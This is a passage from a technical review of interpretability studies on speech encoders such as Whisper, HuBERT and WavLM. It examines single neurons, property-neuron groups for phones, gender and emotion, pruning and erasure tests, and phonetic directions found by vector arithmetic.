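That makes it unlikely that the labels result from one particular set of clips or a bug in Reid's code. It is weaker evidence that Reid described the sounds correctly, because Sadov knew what he was supposed to hear and didn't report how many of the 50 matched. Sadov also described at least one neuron differently. In *FREUD*, the documentation he wrote for his software under the name ksadov, he described neuron 38 as most active at the start of an exclamation, adding a question mark. Reid labeled the same neuron as a microphone turning on. The neuron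 could be responding to a sudden onset of sound, which would fit both descriptions, or one of them could be wrong.

Beyond the neurons in the table, Sadov noted that those with a recognisable feature tended to track speech sounds rather than meanings. A possible exception was neuron 1110, which was active before pauses where the transcript would have a comma. Single coordinates of the residual stream in the same block were much harder to interpret. He listed two with odd patterns, one of which alternated between high and low about every 0.7 seconds, but he couldn't identify what either represented.

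Sadov objected to single neurons mainly because of their negative activations. He reasoned that if a neuron's value tracked a phone linearly, strongly positive values should mean that the phone is present and strongly negative values that it is absent. But neuron 0 had [m] at both extremes, and the other neurons in the table seemed to him to show the same pattern. In neuron 1, isolated negative values tended to fall on "s" and occasionally on "r" or "t". He also found values between −0.17 and −0.15 just before and after strong positive peaks. He considered this "bookending" stronger evidence of nonlinear encoding than Reid's mixed sounds.

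### Why the negative values may sit beside the peaks

GELU offers a simpler explanation, though this is an inference from the shape of the function and Sadov didn't test it. Reid and Sadov both recorded step 1 of Whisper's feed-forward part, which is the output of GELU, since the code numbers the steps from 0 (linear map, GELU, linear map). GELU's output can't go below about −0.17, and the values beside Sadov's peaks lie right at that minimum.

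Suppose a neuron's input is −3 during unrelated speech, rises to 2 during [m], and then falls back. The input has to pass through the region around −0.75, where GELU's output is lowest, as it rises and again as it falls. The table shows this for neuron A, along with a second invented neuron, B.

| Time | A: input | A: output | B: input | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | −3 | −0.004 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
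| 20 ms | −0.75 | −0.17 | −0.75 | −0.17 |
| 40 ms | 2 | 1.95 | 2 | 1.95 |
| 60 ms | −0.75 | −0.17 | −0.75 | −0.17 |
| 80 ms | −3 | −0.004 | −0.008 | −0.004 |

The input to neuron A only rises and falls with the sound, but its output dips on both sides of the peak. These dips can occur without a special encoding of [m].

This would also explain why a search for the most negative activations keeps returning the neuron's preferred sound. The search finds frames with inputs near −0.75 rather than the frames that match the neuron least. If the neuron's input is usually far below −0.75, the frames found will mostly be the edges of its preferred sound or other sounds that partly match it. The isolated negatives of neuron 1 fit this fairly well, because "s" resembles "sh" and "ch" begins with a [t].

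The explanation is still only a guess, because neuron B would look the same in Sadov's recordings. Neuron B's input starts near zero and really does drop before and after the peak, as it might if the encoder were sharpening the contrast between a sound and its neighbours, but the two neurons' outputs are identical to three decimal places. Recording the input to GELU (step 0) would show whether the explanation is right.

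If Sadov's neurons are like A, the bookending is no longer evidence against the idea that a neuron's input tracks a phone linearly. But later layers receive the neuron's output, which includes the dips. At each edge of the sound, the block adds the neuron's value vector with its sign reversed, at about 9% of its peak strength, so the encoding they receive is slightly nonlinear even in the simple case. GELU's dip doesn't explain the several sounds that Reid heard at positive activations, and those sounds remain the better reason to doubt that neurons 1 and 3 each represent a single phone.

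### Labelling neurons without a listener

Labelling neurons by ear is slow, and Whisper's largest encoder has 163,840 of them. *AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) automated the labelling for models that classify everyday sounds. A captioning model describes each clip, and a language model summarises what the captions of the clips that most activate a neuron have in common. The software then deletes any point that also appears in the summary for the clips that least activate that neuron, so that a remark that fits the whole dataset, such as "the recording is clear", doesn't become a label.

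The method can be checked on a classifier's output layer, where each unit stands for a known class. Its best version correctly named all 50 output units in AST, a transformer trained with labels. For BEATs, which was trained by self-supervision, it named 76% correctly when the whole model was fine-tuned and 58% when only the last layer was trained on the classes.

Middle layers have no such known answers to check descriptions against. Wu and colleagues paid crowd workers to describe groups of clips, but the results weren't good enough, probably because people find it hard to describe what several sounds have in common. The team therefore rated the descriptions of 120 AST neurons themselves, and the summaries averaged 3.49 out of 5. Reid's task was easier in one respect, because the alphabet already provides names for speech sounds.

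They also switched off all the neurons whose description mentioned a given class. In AST, this lowered the model's confidence score by 10.73 for that class and 6.83 for the others, so the descriptions partly predicted the neurons' causal effect, but the damage was far from specific to that class. In BEATs with only the last layer trained, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.55.

Wu and colleagues found that the share of neurons with no common theme among their top clips fell with depth in AST but stayed about level in the BEATs model that had learned mostly without labels. They concluded that self-supervision encourages polysemantic neurons. If that were also true of speech encoders, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 would have fewer nameable neurons than Whisper. But none of the models they tested was a speech encoder, and their test for a common theme was coarse, requiring only that at least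 four captions touch on the same one of 11 broad topics.

The method would need changes to reproduce Reid's table, because it gives each clip one activation and one caption, and a phone lasts only a fraction of a second. A captioning model would most likely produce "a person speaking" whether the neuron had responded to [m] or to [s].

Later work on automatic labels has added checks that Reid's study lacks. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) uses a language model that accepts audio to label features in a system that generates speech. A label passes only if the feature's top clips have something in common, the label predicts which clips the language model hasn't heard will activate the feature, and repeated runs give similar labels. The paper also swaps labels between features to test how well wrong labels do. These checks would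 all work on Reid's 50 neurons.

No comparable table seems to exist for a larger Whisper encoder. The closest work, *Encoder-Side Neuron Identification and Amplification for Acoustic Perception in Large Audio-Language Models* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), scores every neuron in encoders of that size but doesn't name any of them. A neuron's score is its peak activation on a real clip minus its peak on random noise of the same length. In a model called Audio Flamingo 3, multiplying the activations of the 50 top-scoring neurons by 16 raised accuracy from 13.1% to 38.8% on questions about the speaker's voice, in recordings where the spoken words suggest a wrong answer. Amplifying 50 random neurons gave 13.2%.

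Most neurons in the large encoder scored close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with Reid's table. In that table, 37 of 50 neurons seemed to track a speech sound, and such a neuron should peak higher on a clip containing its sound than on noise. Neurons in the large encoder may be less tied to speech sounds than those in Whisper tiny, or their responses may be too small or too rare to show up in an average over clips. Until someone checks them by listening, it isn't safe to assume that four out of five neurons in a large encoder would get a label.

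## Which groups of neurons carry phones, gender, speaker and emotion?

Lin and colleagues started from labels, such as a phone or the speaker's gender, and searched whole layers of MelHuBERT for the group of neurons associated with each one. This differs from naming neurons by ear, which means going through them one at a time. They called the neurons they found property neurons, and could then remove a group to see what the model lost.

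### How to find a property neuron

The search covers the 3,072 neurons in each block's feed-forward hidden layer and uses recordings with phone labels.

1. In each frame, rank the neurons by the absolute value of their activation (GELU can output small negative values) and count the top 1%, about 31 neurons, as active.
2. For each phone, work out how often each neuron is active. A neuron that is active in more than 1% of the [ah] frames goes on the list for [ah].
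3. Sort the phones into groups. For phone classes, these are 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants and 9 unvoiced consonants. A neuron belongs to a group if it is on the lists of at least 80% of the group's phones.
4. Drop every neuron that belongs to more than one group. Those that remain are the group neurons, and the group neurons of all the classes together are the property neurons.

For gender, Lin and colleagues made two lists for each phone, one for men and one for women. For pitch, they made three, split at about 129 and 180 Hz, and left out the unvoiced consonants. They also tried treating each phone as its own group.

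The 1% threshold in step 2 is very low. In each frame, exactly 1% of the neurons are active, so the average neuron is active in 1% of the frames of any phone, and any neuron above that average gets onto a list. A neuron active in 1.1% of the [ah] frames passes, as does one active in 90% of them.

With a bar this low, a neuron can also pass by chance. In a sample of 1,000 frames, a neuron whose true rate is exactly 1% will pass about 42% of the time. The 80% rule removes most of these chance passes, since such a neuron would have only about a 0.3% chance of passing for 12 of the 15 vowels if the results for different vowels were independent. But the rule doesn't make the remaining neurons any more selective. The table illustrates this with four invented neurons, giving the number of phones for which each passes the 1% bar.

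| Neuron | Vowels (of 15) | Voiced consonants (of 15) | Unvoiced consonants (of 9) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0 | 0 | Vowel |
| B | 12 | 11 | 7 | Vowel |
| C | 15 | 12 | 0 | None |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

Neuron B counts as a vowel neuron even though it is active more often than chance for 18 of the 24 consonants. Those 18 are 11 of the 15 consonants in one group and 7 of the 9 in the other, and both shares fall just short of the 80% needed for a label. Neuron D responds to a single vowel, as the neurons Reid was listening for would, but it gets a label only if each phone is its own group. For gender, a neuron on 32 of the 39 lists for women and 31 of the 39 for men would count as female, because only the share for women reaches 80%.

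The ranking in step 1 could also miss a neuron that tracks [m] perfectly, because its activations might be too small to reach the top 31 in any frame.

### Phones, gender and pitch in four encoders

Before picking out property neurons, Lin and colleagues compared the phones' lists using multidimensional scaling, which places phones with similar lists close together on a map. Vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants took up separate areas. Nasals such as [m] and [n] were near each other, as were the diphthongs, and semi-vowels such as [w] and [y] were between the vowels and the other consonants.

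The map depends only on which neurons are active for which phones, so phones that sound alike must share many active neurons. This is more consistent with Reid's neuron for "sh", "ch" and "j" than with an encoder that has a separate set of neurons for every phone.

Lin and colleagues compared layers by measuring how tightly each class clustered on the map. Phone classes clustered well in every layer and best in the 8th of the 12. Gender and pitch clustered tightly only in the first two layers and the last. The middle layers also had far fewer property neurons for gender and pitch.

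They repeated the measurement on HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, another self-supervised speech encoder. Most of the models had clear clusters for all three properties, but wav2vec 2.0 scored particularly low on gender and pitch. Fine-tuning MelHuBERT to recognise phones hardly changed its phone clusters, while fine-tuning it to identify speakers made the gender and pitch clusters much tighter.

The groups also overlapped. In the first layer, gender and pitch shared a relatively large number of property neurons, which makes sense because men's voices are usually lower. A "male" neuron may therefore really be a low-pitch neuron. Recordings of low-voiced women and high-voiced men would help to tell the two apart, but Lin and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

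### Taking the neurons out

Lin and colleagues first tested the property neurons by pruning, which means permanently deleting neurons. They deleted about 80% of MelHuBERT's neurons but kept the property neurons for phones, gender and pitch, then trained the smaller model until it stopped improving. For comparison, they made another model of about the same size by deleting the neurons with the smallest weights. The model that kept its property neurons was better at recognising phones, identifying speakers and reconstructing pitch. Protecting property neurons also helped when they pruned fine-tuned models down to about 5% of their neurons.

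Pruning by weight size may be easy to beat, though. In *PARP*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deleted individual weights from wav2vec 2.0 and then fine-tuned it on 10 hours of transcribed speech. They could delete 60% to 80% of the weights with little loss. When they deleted the smallest 90% all at once, the word error rate was 92.0%, hardly better than the 94.5% from deleting 90% at random. Their more gradual method reduced it to 33.6%. Whole neurons may behave differently from individual weights, but these results are a reason to compare with random pruning too.

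The extra training also makes the final score harder to interpret. During that training, the remaining neurons can take over the deleted neurons' functions, so the score doesn't show exactly where the information was originally.

Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in their other test by doing no training after removing the neurons. They took a MelHuBERT model already fine-tuned to identify speakers, found its male and female group neurons, and set those neurons' value vectors to zero, so they no longer added anything to the residual stream. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose.

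| Group erased | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Male neurons | 22.43 | 2.24 |
| Female neurons | 4.1 | 18.58 |

Lin and colleagues didn't erase random groups of the same size, so we don't know how much damage erasing any group of that size would do. However, the two erasures partly control for each other. Erasing a random group should worsen results for men and women about equally, whereas erasing one of these groups mostly worsened results for men and erasing the other mostly worsened results for women.

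What the female neurons encode is less clear, because the model's task was to identify speakers, not their gender. The neurons might encode that the speaker is a woman, in which case the model without them would label women as male speakers. Or they might encode details that distinguish one woman from another, and removing them would lead the model to confuse women with each other. Counting which speakers the model confused would show which explanation is right.

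Whether a property is necessary also depends on the task. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) reports that removing gender information from each layer of speech recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT had minimal effect on the transcripts. The study used linear erasure, which removes directions rather than neurons.

### Neurons for speakers

With hundreds of speakers, almost no neuron would be exclusive to one of them. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the speaker labels with a few clusters found by an unsupervised algorithm.

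MelHuBERT's 9th-layer vectors were sorted into three sound clusters: one mostly of vowels, one of vowels and voiced consonants, and one mainly of consonants. Whole recordings were sorted into two voice clusters, one 97% male and the other 90% female, using i-vectors, which are compact statistical summaries of a voice that can be computed without speaker labels. The "cluster neurons" are those that belong to only one sound cluster or only one voice cluster. Because there are just two voice clusters, the neurons that belong to only one of them are closer to gender neurons than to neurons for particular people.

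Lin, Cheng and colleagues then pruned MelHuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 in two ways. One-shot pruning deleted all the other neurons in a single step, which left an average of 867 per block in MelHuBERT and 780 in wav2vec 2.0. Gradual pruning deleted 128 neurons per block at a time, with 25,000 steps of training in between, until 512 were left. The table gives the accuracy of speaker identification.

| Neurons protected | MelHuBERT, one-shot | MelHuBERT, gradual | wav2vec 2.0, one-shot | wav2vec 2.0, gradual |
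|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 63.96% | 63.96% | 75.18% | 75.18% |
| None (ordinary pruning) | 54.08% | 51.04% | 63.42% | 57.41% |
| Cluster neurons | 62.96% | 52.66% | 70.67% | 58.34% |
| Property neurons from 2024 | 58.27% | 54.10% | 66.05% | 57.35% |

In one-shot pruning, protecting the cluster neurons reduced MelHuBERT's loss from almost 10 points to 1, and wav2vec 2.0's from almost 12 to 4.5. In gradual pruning, protecting them gained only 1.6 points for MelHuBERT and 0.9 for wav2vec 2.0 over ordinary pruning. The gradually pruned models were trained between steps, which may have let other neurons take over, but they also ended up with fewer neurons, so it is hard to tell which explains the smaller gain.

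The unpruned wav2vec 2.0 identified speakers more accurately than MelHuBERT, although it scored low on gender and pitch in the 2024 study. It may encode information about voices in activations too small to reach the top 1%, or in the exact sizes of activations, which the lists don't record.

Many of the cluster neurons were chosen because they were associated with a broad class of sounds, yet protecting them during one-shot pruning left MelHuBERT's phone error rate unchanged at 9.11%. When Lin, Cheng and colleagues stopped protecting the sound-cluster neurons during gradual pruning, speaker identification accuracy fell from 52.66% to 48.84%, a bigger drop than when they stopped protecting the voice-cluster neurons (to 49.86%). They point to earlier findings that phonetic information helps a model learn to recognise speakers. These neurons may also respond to both voices and sounds, in which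 case the search may have labelled them by whichever property it was given.

Pruned models can beat the originals, which makes their scores harder to interpret. One-shot pruning that protected the cluster neurons raised MelHuBERT's accuracy from 72.24% to 82.64% at recognising what a speaker wants done. Lin, Cheng and colleagues suspect that the full model was overfitting slightly. When Lai and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller wav2vec 2.0 on only 10 minutes of speech, pruning 10% of the weights cut its word error rate from 49.3% to 38.0%.

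### Why more classes leave fewer neurons

When Lin, Cheng and colleagues used 39 or 100 sound clusters instead of three, few voice-cluster neurons remained except in the first and last layers. This is largely because of how they defined such a neuron. It counts only if, for exactly one of the two voice clusters, it passes the 1% bar in every sound cluster. A neuron with an independent 90% chance of passing in each sound cluster would pass in all three 73% of the time, in all 39 only 1.6% of the time, and in all 100 almost never.

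The drop therefore suggests that few neurons indicate a woman's voice in every sound she makes. A neuron might do so in vowels but not in [s], in which case its activity would depend on both gender and phone.

The sound-cluster neurons are also likely to become rarer as the number of clusters grows, for a different reason. Suppose a neuron responds to [m], [n] and [ng]. With three broad clusters, all three sounds may fall into the same cluster, and the neuron counts as exclusive. With 39 clusters, they may fall into three different ones, and the search discards the neuron. It would keep a neuron that responds only to [m] as long as [m] has its own cluster. But 100 clusters would probably split some phones across several clusters, and the search could then discard even a neuron that responds to every [m] and nothing else.

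The result for 39 clusters is therefore better evidence about phones than the result for 100. If most neurons responded to a single phone, going from three clusters to 39 should leave plenty of neurons exclusive to one sound cluster. Like the map of phones, the 39-cluster result suggests that related phones share neurons. However, Lin, Cheng and colleagues say that the search generally finds fewer neurons as the number of classes grows, which they consider an inherent drawback of the method.

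But the low threshold exaggerates how much phones share neurons. A neuron that is active in 60% of the [m] frames and 1.2% of the [n] frames counts as shared between them. A higher threshold might reveal many neurons that respond almost exclusively to one phone, so finding few exclusive neurons with the low one is only weak evidence that they are rare.

Performance also fell. With 39 clusters, gradually pruned MelHuBERT identified 49.98% of speakers and had a phone error rate of 14.26%. Lin, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to having too few neurons to protect. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary pruning protects no neurons and did better on both tasks, at 51.04% and 12.28%.

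### How few coordinates are enough?

In *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023) asked how many neurons a simple classifier needs, rather than deleting neurons from a model. They studied two convolutional networks, one trained to identify Arabic dialects and the other to recognise speakers, and two transformers trained to reconstruct hidden parts of the audio.

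They called the units of all four models neurons, but the transformer units are coordinates of the residual stream, taken from each block's 768-number output and averaged over the recording.

Chowdhury and colleagues joined the outputs of all the layers into one long vector and trained a linear classifier on it for each property. They ranked the coordinates by the size of their weights in the classifier. Then they retrained the classifier on the top 1%, 5%, 10% and so on, until its accuracy came within about a point of the original. As a control, they did the same with equally many random coordinates. These are the results for the 12-layer transformer, which has 9,216 coordinates in total:

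| Property | Accuracy with all | Share needed | Accuracy with top coordinates | Accuracy with random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98.14% | 10% | 98.14% | 87.99% |
| Recording channel | 96.55% | 10% | 95.71% | 92.49% |
| Language (of seven) | 76.24% | 50% | 76.43% | 72.53% |
| Arabic dialect (of five) | 39.22% | 15% | 38.06% | 31.45% |

The recording channel is whether the speech came from satellite television, high-quality video or a telephone. Its share of the speaker-recognition network's 11,100 units was 1%, the lowest for any property in any of the models.

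Random coordinates often did almost as well as the best ones. In the smaller, three-layer transformer, the top 15% of coordinates gave 98.32% on gender and a random 15% gave 97.44%. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that gender and channel are redundant, meaning that many different parts of the network contain enough information to recover them.

A feature can be redundant without the network storing several copies of it. If the direction for gender has a small weight on every coordinate, a classifier can add up the small contributions from any large sample of coordinates. Gender would then be a distributed feature, as one would expect in a residual stream whose axes are close to arbitrary. These results therefore don't conflict with Lin and colleagues' discovery of gender groups in the hidden layer.

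Chowdhury and colleagues also kept only the bottom 20% of coordinates, this time without retraining the classifier. The 12-layer transformer's accuracy on gender fell to 55.87%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. Those coordinates may still carry information about gender, because the classifier gave them its smallest weights when it could also use better coordinates. A new classifier trained on them alone might have been more accurate.

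Chowdhury and colleagues' counts don't support their further conclusion that voice identity takes more units than gender. In the speaker-recognition network, voice identity took about 75% of the last layer for English speech, or about 450 units, and random units did as well as the top ones. Gender took 50% of the whole network, or about 5,550 units. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the search for voice identity covered only one layer. About 40% of that network's voice-identity units were also gender units.

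### Emotion in encoders and language models

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) studies three systems that combine a speech encoder with a language model. The emotion-sensitive neurons it identifies are all in the language model, so the results show how the language model uses the encoder's output, not how the encoder stores emotion.

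These language models use gated units, and Zhao and colleagues recorded the gate, the factor that controls how much of a neuron's signal gets through. For each emotion, they measured how often each gate was positive when the model answered correctly. The method that gave the best separation ranked neurons by the gap between their highest and second-highest rates across emotions. They set the gates of the top 0.5% to zero and tested the model on other recordings, then did the same with five random groups of equal size. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

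| Model | Same emotion | Other emotions | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −13.50 | +1.75 | +0.32 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.65 | +0.44 | −0.51 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.63 | +0.70 | −0.13 |

The damage from silencing these neurons was therefore specific to one emotion on average, and much greater than the damage from silencing random groups of the same size. As the groups grew larger, the damage increasingly spread to other emotions. Amplifying the neurons instead raised accuracy on their emotion by about 2 to 3 points.

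The results depended heavily on how the neurons were chosen. When Zhao and colleagues took the neurons that were most often active for an emotion, silencing them in Audio Flamingo 3 lowered its score by 34.62 points on that emotion and 35.30 on the others. Those neurons therefore mattered to the model's performance, but not for any particular emotion. Lin and colleagues' method also starts from how often neurons are active, but it then removes those that belong to several groups. It doesn't require a minimum gap between the groups, whereas the ranking that worked best in Zhao and colleagues' study in effect does.

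The closest evidence on emotion inside an encoder comes from *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026). They studied a transformer trained by self-supervision on general audio, not just speech, with 12 blocks of 3,072 neurons each. They looked for neurons active for only a few classes in a dataset. On recordings of acted emotions, anger and happiness shared 22 such neurons. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on both emotions and hardly affected the other emotions, while zeroing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects.

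Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons track arousal, since angry and happy speech are both energetic. In that case, a neuron found by searching for anger may not represent anger. The gender neurons they found were more consistent across datasets. Neurons for female voices in one dataset overlapped mainly with those for female voices in another.

They also found almost twice as many class-specific neurons per class as in a network of the same design trained with labels (102 against 55). This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that self-supervision encourages polysemantic neurons, but the two findings could both be true, because a neuron can be specific within each of two datasets and still respond to unrelated things across them. For example, the neurons for coughs in one sound dataset overlapped more with the neurons for dogs in another than with that second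 dataset's neurons for coughs.

*Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) describes the same method as Huang and colleagues, which amplifies encoder neurons that respond more to real sound than to noise. In the audio-language models Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5, most of the selected neurons were in the encoder's last layer, while in Kimi-Audio they were more spread out. The method doesn't link the neurons to particular emotions or voices.

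### A necessary group can be made of mixed neurons

Erasing the male neurons showed that MelHuBERT needs them to identify men, but these neurons may also respond to sounds other than men's voices.

Removing a group of neurons can do damage that looks highly specific even if every neuron in the group is polysemantic. For example, 100 neurons might all respond to women's voices, while each also responds to a different other feature, such as [m], laughter or traffic. If each of these other features is spread evenly over 100 neurons, only one of which is in the group, removing the group would delete the entire signal for women's voices but only 1% of the signal for each other feature.

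Gender's overlaps with pitch and voice identity suggest that real groups are at least partly mixed, although those properties are related, unlike the ones in this example. Removing a whole group at once can't show how mixed it is, so researchers would have to test each neuron in the group against a list of other features.

A group of neurons can be selective without being necessary. When Kawamura and colleagues silenced 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, the main change they reported was that the model got better at recognising country and pop.

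Comparisons with random groups of the same size help to show whether the choice of neurons mattered. The studies differ in whether they made one:

| Study | Units | Test | Equal-sized random groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden layer of a speech encoder | Pruning and erasure | No |
| Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | Hidden layer of two speech encoders | Pruning | No |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Layer outputs of four speech models | Training a classifier on a subset | Yes |
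| Kawamura and colleagues | Hidden layer of a general audio encoder | Silencing | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gates in a language model | Silencing and amplifying | Yes |
| *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* | Hidden layer of audio encoders | Amplifying | Yes |

The two studies that removed neurons from a speech encoder's hidden layer are thus the ones that lack this control. Its absence matters less for the erasure of male and female neurons, because the opposite pattern of damage already rules out a purely general loss of capacity. It matters more for pruning, where comparing with a random group of equal size would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing property neurons and how much from avoiding a poor choice based on weight size.

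## Are phonetic features directions that run across many units?

Studies of single neurons and groups of neurons choose from the coordinates a network already has. A direction gives every coordinate a weight, which may be large, small or zero. Since 2023, several studies have found directions for phonetic properties in speech encoders, mostly in the residual stream and with simple methods. But the usual measurements can't show whether those directions run across many coordinates.

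### Three ways to find a direction

Voicing is the vibration of the vocal cords that distinguishes [b] from [p] and [z] from [s]. The simplest way to find a direction for voicing is to average the vectors for voiced frames, average those for unvoiced frames, and subtract one average from the other. A linear probe is a classifier that learns one weight per coordinate and predicts the label from the weighted sum. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no labels, finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

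These methods can give different results on the same data. Suppose coordinate 1 equals voicing (0 or 1) plus loudness, coordinate 2 equals loudness alone, and loudness varies four times as much as voicing.

| Method | Direction found | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | (1, 0) | Loudness averages out |
| Linear probe | (1, −1) | Subtracting coordinate 2 removes loudness |
| PCA on single frames | about (0.72, 0.70) | Most of the variation is in loudness |

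So voicing takes up one coordinate with the first method and two with the second, while PCA mostly captures loudness. Averaging each phone's frames before running PCA reduces the loudness problem.

### One coordinate or a thousand

Suppose a layer has four coordinates, and voicing adds a vector of length 2 along some direction. If the direction is (1, 0, 0, 0), voicing adds (2, 0, 0, 0) to the frame. If it is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), voicing adds (1, 1, 1, 1). In both cases, the dot product of the added vector with the direction is 2. In a layer with 1,024 coordinates, an evenly spread direction would have a weight of about 0.03 on each.

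A rotation turns a code that holds each feature in a single neuron into one that spreads each feature across many. Vector arithmetic, PCA and linear probes work equally well on both codes. A successful probe shows that a feature has a direction, but that direction could lie along one neuron or run across all of them.

### Adding and subtracting phones

In word vectors, king − man + woman is close to queen. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, tested the same arithmetic on phones. [d] and [t] differ in voicing, so [d] − [t] should be a voicing vector, and adding it to [p] should give something close to [b].

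The models tested were the LARGE versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, all trained on English. The test recordings were English sentences from the TIMIT dataset and words in 95 other languages from the VoxAngeles dataset. The analogies came from PanPhon, a database that describes phones by features such as voicing and lip rounding. There were 236 sets of four phones for English and 468 for the other languages, covering 19 features in all.

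The score uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. An analogy succeeds if [p] + [d] − [t] is more similar to [b] than a random other phone is, but less similar than another recording of [b]. Choi and colleagues averaged over random samples of each phone and required the confidence intervals not to overlap. The table shows the share of analogies that succeeded at each encoder's best layer.

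| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs (a compact summary of the spectrum) | 19% | 19% |
| Log-Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

About two thirds of the analogies for the other languages include a phone that English lacks, and WavLM still did as well on them as on English. But the test pools the 95 languages, so it doesn't show that the arithmetic works in each language, and it covers only the 57 of their 567 phones that occurred often enough to use.

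The lower baseline is also rather easy to beat. [p] and [d] both resemble [b] more than a random phone does, so a mixture of them may beat the baseline for that reason alone. Suppose all phone vectors have length 1, with a cosine of 0.5 between phones that differ in one feature and 0.25 between phones that differ in two. Then [p] + [d] − [t] has a cosine of 0.61 with [b], but its distance from [b] is 1, which is as long as the [b] vector itself. Using [p] alone as the baseline would be a harder test.

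MFCCs are a second reason for caution. When Choi and colleagues cut out each phone's audio before computing the MFCCs, the success rate rose to 67% for English and 50% for the other languages. This was higher than wav2vec 2.0 in both cases and higher than HuBERT for the other languages, so some of the structure is already in the audio. However, they point out that all MFCC vectors have cosines close to 1 with each other, so the margins between success and failure are very small.

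A further test checked whether shifts such as [b] − [p] and [d] − [t] point in the same direction. Fewer analogies qualified, but the encoders again did better than the spectral features. On this test their best layers were usually in the middle, whereas HuBERT and WavLM had done best at the last layer on the main test.

### Does a longer vector mean more voicing?

WavLM outputs only vectors, so Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder, a network that turns WavLM's final-layer vectors back into audio. They computed a voicing vector by subtracting the average vector for all unvoiced consonants from the average for all voiced ones. Then they added between −5 and 5 times this vector to one phone in a recording and measured the resulting sound. They did the same for seven other features.

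Voicing lowers a consonant's average frequency, and adding more of the voicing vector lowered it gradually. In [b], adding the vector made vocal cord vibration start earlier, and adding a large amount extended the vibration into the closure before the lips open. Subtracting the vector delayed the start. All eight features changed the sound in the direction phonetics predicts, though not always in proportion to the amount added or subtracted, and some effects levelled off when the phone already had the property. The rounding vector worked even on [i], the vowel of "see", which has no rounded counterpart in English.

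The length of the vector therefore controls the degree of the property, at least in WavLM and with this vocoder. But the experiment changed the vector and measured the resulting sound, so whether a naturally half-voiced [b] lies halfway along the direction would need a separate measurement. The vocoder was also trained on these vectors after WavLM's training had ended, so its response doesn't show that WavLM's own layers use the voicing direction.

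### Voicing, or [b] against [p]?

A direction can have a misleading name, just as a neuron can. If voicing were one fixed vector that the encoder adds to every voiced phone, any pair of phones that differed only in voicing would give that vector. Vectors from single pairs had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the vector from the full data. Choi and colleagues think this is because many pairs differ in several features. They tried all possible pairs, so the figure doesn't show how closely vectors from the pairs with the fewest other differences match the full-data vector.

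In *Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis*, Nakamura, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in WavLM without using labels. Independent component analysis rescales the vectors so they vary equally in all directions, then looks for axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. Among 100 such axes, one had [b] at one end and [p] at the other, and another had [z] and [s]. That looks more like several specific contrasts than a single voicing direction. But the researchers examined only the five most extreme examples at each end, and an axis that peaks on [b] may also respond to [d]. They also didn't compare the learned axes with WavLM's original coordinates, which would have shown whether any coordinate already carried a contrast by itself.

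Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, found that the shift from "shirt" to "shirts" in wav2vec 2.0 also leads from "cheese" to "cheeses". Calling this a plural direction would be misleading, because after they trained a linear map to pick out whatever distinguishes words, the shift worked almost as well for verbs, as in "own" and "owns". It also worked for "beside" and "besides", where the ending is not an inflection. They conclude that the direction tracks a regular sound pattern in English vocabulary.

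### Neighbouring phones

One frame's vector also contains information about the phones before and after the current one. If the encoder used the same voicing direction for all of these phones, a voicing component in the vector could come from either the current phone or the previous one.

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested whether the encoder represents a phone's features separately from those of its neighbours. They took the vector at the centre of each phone. They then computed one voicing vector by comparing frames whose current phone was voiced with frames whose current phone was unvoiced, another by making the same comparison for the previous phone, and so on, up to two phones away in each direction. Eight features at five positions gave 40 vectors.

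Vectors for different positions were close to perpendicular in WavLM's final layer. The features were related to each other in similar ways at each position. The vectors for high and low vowels pointed in nearly opposite directions, while those for nasality and voicing pointed in partly similar directions. In all three encoders and at every layer, vectors from the same position were more alike than vectors from different positions. Vectors were also shorter for positions farther from the current phone.

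Random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.025. The result is still informative because an encoder that simply blurred neighbouring frames together would give the previous phone's voicing vector the same direction as the current phone's.

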